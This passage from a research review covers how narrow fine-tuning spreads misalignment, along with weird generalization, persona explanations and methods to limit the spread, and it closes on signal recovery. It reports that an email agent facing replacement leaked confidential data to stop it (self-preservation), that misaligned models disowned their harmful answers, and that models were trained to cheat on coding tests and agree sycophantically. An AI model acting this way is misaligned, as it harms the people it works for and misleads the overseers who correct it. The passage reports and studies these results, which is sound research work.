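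The proxy data showed the assistant correcting users who had named the wrong capital city. Gradient projection best combined mathematical skill with honest disagreement, and the KL penalty and the representation constraint also looked promising. Safe LoRA again did poorly. The team suspected that training a raw model to be an assistant makes it more sycophantic. If so, the weight difference that Safe LoRA uses would point in the wrong direction.

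This ranking is much less certain than the one for medical advice. The team repeated the training with six random seeds, and the 95% confidence intervals were wide for every method, including plain training on the task. Gradient projection also has no obvious strength setting, so it produced a single result where other methods produced a curve. The experiment is a reason to try gradient projection elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the method beats the KL penalty.

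In both experiments, a researcher who read the data could have guessed what might go wrong. Azarbal and colleagues acknowledged this and warned that subtler biases might behave differently. A developer who noticed the problem in the mathematics dataset could add some wrong proposals for the assistant to correct, so proxy data matter most when nobody has noticed the problem.

### Coloured points and trigger words

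The team also varied the proxy data in the mathematics experiment to see how far protection spreads from a small set of examples. Examples about greatest common divisors reduced sycophancy on that subject, but examples about more distant subjects did not. The team built a toy model to study this under simpler conditions.

They gave a small Gemma model a trigger word and the coordinates of a point in a square, and it had to answer with a colour. The words came from seven categories: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings of characters. For the first six categories the correct colour was orange or green, depending on the point's position, and for random strings it was green or blue. The model learned this from 12 words per category with 20 points each. It then answered perfectly on new points and new words, so they used this version as the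 "aligned" starting model.

Next, the team changed the rule only for positive emotions, so that points in the upper half of the square became blue and the rest orange. They fine-tuned the model on nine new words from that category, again with 20 points each. It learned the new rule, but its accuracy in every other category fell to zero. Random guessing among three colours would have been right about a third of the time, so the model was consistently wrong, not just unsure of the old rule. Researchers call such a loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting, and Azarbal and colleagues suggested viewing emergent misalignment as a case of it.

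They then tried to prevent the damage by adding 20 data points for a single word from another category to the fine-tuning data. The model usually got that word right but still failed on other words, even those in the same category. With random strings, however, adding one string restored much of the accuracy on unseen strings.

With five words from a single category, accuracy rose within that category. For objects, foods, actions and animals, the improvement eventually spread to other categories. Negative emotions were the most resistant, as accuracy on them improved slowly and adding them to the data rarely improved accuracy in other categories.

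Proxy data seem to help most in situations similar to the ones they cover, and situations similar to the fine-tuning task seem hardest to protect. Negative emotions are close in meaning to positive ones, which may be why it was so hard to keep the new rule from spreading to them. The toy model has no harmful behaviour, and the team did not claim that it captures the whole problem. Still, it suggests that developers should choose proxy data for coverage and check subjects close to the task especially carefully.

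*em-risky_financial-narrow*, by the developer cds-jb, describes a practical case of the same difficulty. The developer fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-14B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, one of them with a KL penalty on good answers to general questions. The copy without the penalty gave misaligned answers to 33.5% of questions outside finance. The copy with the penalty gave none, although 23.8% of its answers to financial questions were misaligned. But the model had still misbehaved on topics that the first set of good answers didn't cover, so the developer had to add 1,500 answers about values and identity. Those additions alone equal a quarter of the training set, so this result falls outside the limit that Azarbal and colleagues had set themselves.

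### The cost of staying close to the original model

The effect of a KL penalty depends on which data a developer applies it to. Azarbal and colleagues applied it to the proxy data, which leaves the model free to change on the task. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the task data, where it works directly against learning. When the model was trained on bad medical advice, their penalty reduced general misalignment from 19.75% to 1.58%, but it also reduced misalignment on medical questions from 51.73% to 35.77%. The drop on medical questions means that the model learned less of what the data taught.

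The same happened with a harmless task, algebra problems in which Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy on the first altered version, while fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at zero. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, accuracy was 44.55% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. So the penalty seems to hinder learning most when the task contradicts what the model already does.

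*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives on data with no harmful content and tested whether fine-tuning made models more likely to endorse narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic statements. Ordinary fine-tuning did so after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens (word fragments) of training. The KL penalty and ORPO, which combines ordinary training with pairs of better and worse answers, produced almost no change.

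Stability on that test did not make models resistant to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. When models were trained on school mathematics problems with the KL penalty, an average of 11.5% of jailbreaks succeeded, the highest rate of the six methods. The rate was 8.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 6.8% with ORPO. The methods differed little on the other three datasets. A developer who used the penalty would therefore still have to test for jailbreaks separately.

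### Teaching the reasons first

The mathematics dataset caused problems because it fitted two rules, agreeing with correct claims and agreeing with everything. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, addresses this kind of ambiguity before fine-tuning begins. After a model's initial training on large amounts of text, the researchers train it on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, a statement of how its developer wants it to behave and why. They then fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour.

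To demonstrate the idea with preferences about cheese, they trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on documents that explained the same preferences in different ways. The first copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

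Li and colleagues also tested the method on a safety problem. They placed a model in the role of a company's email agent, let it discover that the company might replace it, and gave it opportunities to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential information. With the extra training stage, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on good examples with written reasoning, but without the extra stage, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%, respectively. With much more fine-tuning data, this simpler method matched the full method on Qwen3-32B.

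Unlike the methods in the 2025 post, the approach requires millions of words of documents and a stage of training that most users who fine-tune a finished model cannot repeat. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on examples of good behaviour, so their results do not show whether the extra stage would protect a model from later training on bad medical advice.

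## Narrow fine-tuning and broad change: the work with Truthful AI

The bad medical advice and the mathematics dataset in the selective generalization project both had flaws that a careful reader could have noticed. The data in Cocola's December 2025 paper with Betley, Evans and others gave a reader less to notice. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century, even in contexts unrelated to birds. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. These details come from the paper's abstract, which doesn't give the model's name or how often it answered this way.

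Betley and colleagues use the term weird generalization for a broad and unexpected change in behaviour after narrow fine-tuning. It differs from emergent misalignment in its training data. Insecure code and reckless medical advice are harmful, so a developer who read the examples would have a reason to worry about the model. Outdated bird names are harmless, and the resulting behaviour need not be harmful either, although a model whose knowledge of medicine or law was 150 years out of date would be of little use. The researchers also report that someone could exploit the effect to corrupt a model deliberately, and that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent it.

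### Whether anyone could have predicted it

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that another result in Betley and colleagues' paper, which depended on the model's knowledge of a well-known film series, was predictable. Cocola agreed that someone who knew the films well might have anticipated this result, but argued that people will not generally know in advance which extrapolations a model's background knowledge makes available. The example was a proof of concept, meant to show that fine-tuning can lead to generalizations that contradict the training data, and Cocola hoped it would inspire work on less obvious cases. Cocola added that a competing extrapolation was equally reasonable.

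One example is enough to prove that such generalizations can happen. The claim about what people will generally know is harder to support, because it concerns how often they would be surprised. Researchers who choose striking examples tend to pick ones they can explain to readers, and these look predictable afterwards. The link between the bird names and the 19th century, for example, is obvious once one has heard it, but few people would have predicted it.

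The remark about a competing extrapolation strengthens Cocola's case. If two outcomes are equally reasonable, someone with all the relevant knowledge could list both and still not know which one the model would produce. The list might be enough for a developer, though, since they could test for each extrapolation on it, and the dangerous ones are those that nobody lists.

Researchers could measure how common unexpected changes are by asking people to read ordinary fine-tuning datasets and list every change they expect. They would then train models on the datasets, test them on a wide range of questions, including some written by people who had never seen the data, and count the changes nobody had predicted. A large number would support Cocola's general claim, while a small one would suggest that developers mainly need to check more carefully.

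### The persona explanation

A common explanation for both weird generalization and emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning changes the character, or persona, that a model presents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, sets out a version of this idea and notes that many others had discussed it before. In this account, a model first learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters by learning to predict their text. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Each further training example acts as evidence about who the Assistant is, and makes it more like someone who would give that answer to that request.

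One can write this as a rule for updating probabilities:

P(character | data) ∝ P(character) × ∏ᵢ P(answerᵢ | requestᵢ, character).

Suppose that before fine-tuning, a modern assistant is 10,000 times as probable as a 19th-century writer, and that the writer is ten times as likely as the assistant to use each outdated bird name. After four examples the two are equally probable, and after eight the writer is 10,000 times as probable. These numbers are invented, and fine-tuning does not carry out this exact calculation, but they illustrate how examples that are each weak evidence can have a large effect together.

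The rule also fits the finding that training on insecure code did no broad damage when the user had asked for such code. A helpful assistant and a malicious one would both write flawed code on request, so the code is hardly evidence for either. Marks and colleagues also cite other researchers' finding that a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o strongly controls emergent misalignment and appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters.

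The rule is incomplete as a forecasting method. Someone who uses outdated bird names might be a Victorian naturalist, a historian of science or a collector of old field guides, and only the naturalist would think the telegraph was new. The model moves towards one of them depending on how probable each was before fine-tuning, which a developer cannot determine from the dataset.

The model's answers don't point to one particular Victorian either. Marks and colleagues mention that it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct only from 1876 to 1889, whereas the telegraph was a recent invention in the 1840s and 1850s. The model may have picked up a general sense of the period rather than one consistent person. The post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* doubts whether personas can make superintelligent AI safe, but it accepts the explanation for the bird names and puts the persona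 in the 1850s. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully personas explain what AI assistants do.

### Character compared with errors

If fine-tuning works by changing a model's character, data that display a character should have broader effects than data that merely contain mistakes. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They had a model answer users' questions about health, careers and car maintenance in an evil, sycophantic or habitually fabricating character, then fine-tuned the two models on those answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on incorrect advice written without instructions to adopt such a character. Another model scored the fine-tuned models' responses from 0 to 100 for clear intent to harm or control people, or for promoting illegal or unethical acts.

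Training on the evil character produced far more misalignment than training on incorrect advice, which left misalignment scores near zero. Incorrect advice lowered the models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The evil character hardly affected that accuracy, so the misalignment did not come from a general loss of ability.

This supports the persona explanation, but the design of the comparison favours that explanation. The evil answers displayed malice openly and the test looked for malice, so some of the effect is the model doing more of what it had learned. The scoring also excluded answers that were merely wrong, which may be why incorrect advice looked so harmless here when other teams had found broad misalignment after similar training. Of the three characters, the evil one appeared most weakly in new subjects. Bird names are a harder case than any of these, because the model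 has to infer a character that never appears in the data.

### Whether the misaligned persona is consistent

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether misaligned models admit to giving harmful advice. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and asked each model 350 questions on subjects such as discrimination and dangerous advice. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. In another test, they showed a model its own earlier answer next to an invented one and asked which it would be more likely to give.

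The models all behaved harmfully, but only those trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice identified with the misaligned system. Those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the aligned system every time. When the team took the worst of ten answers to each question, between 87% and 93% of these were harmful in the first group, compared with 65% for insecure code, 97% for security advice and 92% for legal advice in the second. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split.

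| Fine-tuning data | Qwen chose the misaligned description | Llama chose the misaligned description | Llama picked its own very harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 96–100% | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 96–100% | 76% | 67% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| Security advice | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 14% | 41% |

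The Qwen model trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. But when Weckauff and colleagues had the models rate themselves from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the three models that chose the aligned description scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. Fine-tuning had therefore partly changed how they described themselves. A preliminary analysis of the models' internal activity found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment corresponded to nearly perpendicular directions, which would allow one to change without the other.

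These results count against the idea that every harmful dataset brings out the same villainous persona. They don't refute the persona explanation, because a dishonest persona would also claim to be aligned and disown its worst answers. But an explanation that fits both outcomes needs to predict which datasets will produce which, and the three researchers could not find the property of the data that separates the two groups. A developer who checked for misalignment by asking the model about itself would have passed three harmful models out of six.

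### How far a change spreads

Personas may be more useful for predicting how far a behaviour will spread than for predicting what it will be. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this with system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a user's message. They proposed that a model has a default persona, which appears when there is no system prompt and also influences the personas that prompts bring out. Training under a prompt should therefore affect behaviour everywhere if the prompt's persona is close to the default, and have mostly local effects if it is more distant.

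They fine-tuned two models on four behaviours under each of 15 prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, confirming users' wrong solutions, cheating on coding tests and reasoning more briefly. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's average internal activity from its default state. Afterwards, they calculated how much stronger the behaviour was under the training prompt than under other prompts. This difference tended to be larger for prompts that had moved the activity further, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Squaring these gives about 0.52 and 0.35, so much of the variation has other causes.

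An intervention gives stronger evidence than the correlations. Zhao and colleagues used ordinary web text to train a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would with no prompt, which reduced the measured distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then taught it each behaviour under the playful prompt. Without the preparatory training, the model confirmed wrong solutions 26 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others, and with it the gap fell to 5.6 points. The gap for cheating on coding tests fell from 18.5 points to about zero, but the gap for mentioning goblins only narrowed from 61.9 to 51.3 points.

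Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked how well the rate of a behaviour in the training subject predicts its rate in another subject. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and varied the amount of data and the training settings. For each pair of subjects, the rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(p_new) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p_trained),

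where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data. With illustrative values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe answers 50% of the time in the training subject would do so about 31% of the time in the other. At 84% in the training subject, the prediction would be about 62%.

The same line fitted all five models well. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out and predicted its behaviour from the other four, the predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe answers. Some models departed from the pattern. For example, OLMo-3-7B had a slope β of 0.16 for the move from extreme sports to medicine, while the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

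Common ways of restraining training, such as LoRA and weight decay (which keeps weights small), hardly changed the slope, so they reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less. Training only the last three layers worked better. For spread from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.37 when training the last three layers and 0.63 when training the first three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

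These results narrow Cocola's argument about predictability. Once researchers have named a trait, chosen two subjects and tested several fine-tuned models, they can often estimate how much of the trait will appear in the next model. But they still have to know what to look for. They would naturally ask whether unsafe medical advice leads to unsafe advice about home repairs, but they would not have thought to look for a relationship between the names of birds and the number of US states.

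### A return to signal recovery

In 2026 Cocola also published in the earlier field, with Gunn, De Candido, Chatziafratis and Hand. *Tunable Latent Generative Priors for Compressed Sensing and Inverse Problems*, submitted in March, concerns the length k of the latent code. Generative priors for inverse problems usually have a fixed complexity. Their method lets the user choose the complexity after training to suit the problem.

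Cocola's 2022 theorem helps explain why the length of the code matters. With the same number of measurements, a code four times as long doubles the theorem's bound on the effect of noise. But a longer code lets a network produce a wider range of signals, which reduces the representation error. The best length therefore depends on the number of measurements and how noisy they are.

In one experiment, the team trained separate models, each with a different k, and used them to recover signals from random measurements. Reconstruction improved significantly when k matched the problem. The benefit of adjustable complexity held across several network designs, types of inverse problem and recovery algorithms, and the paper gives theoretical support for it.
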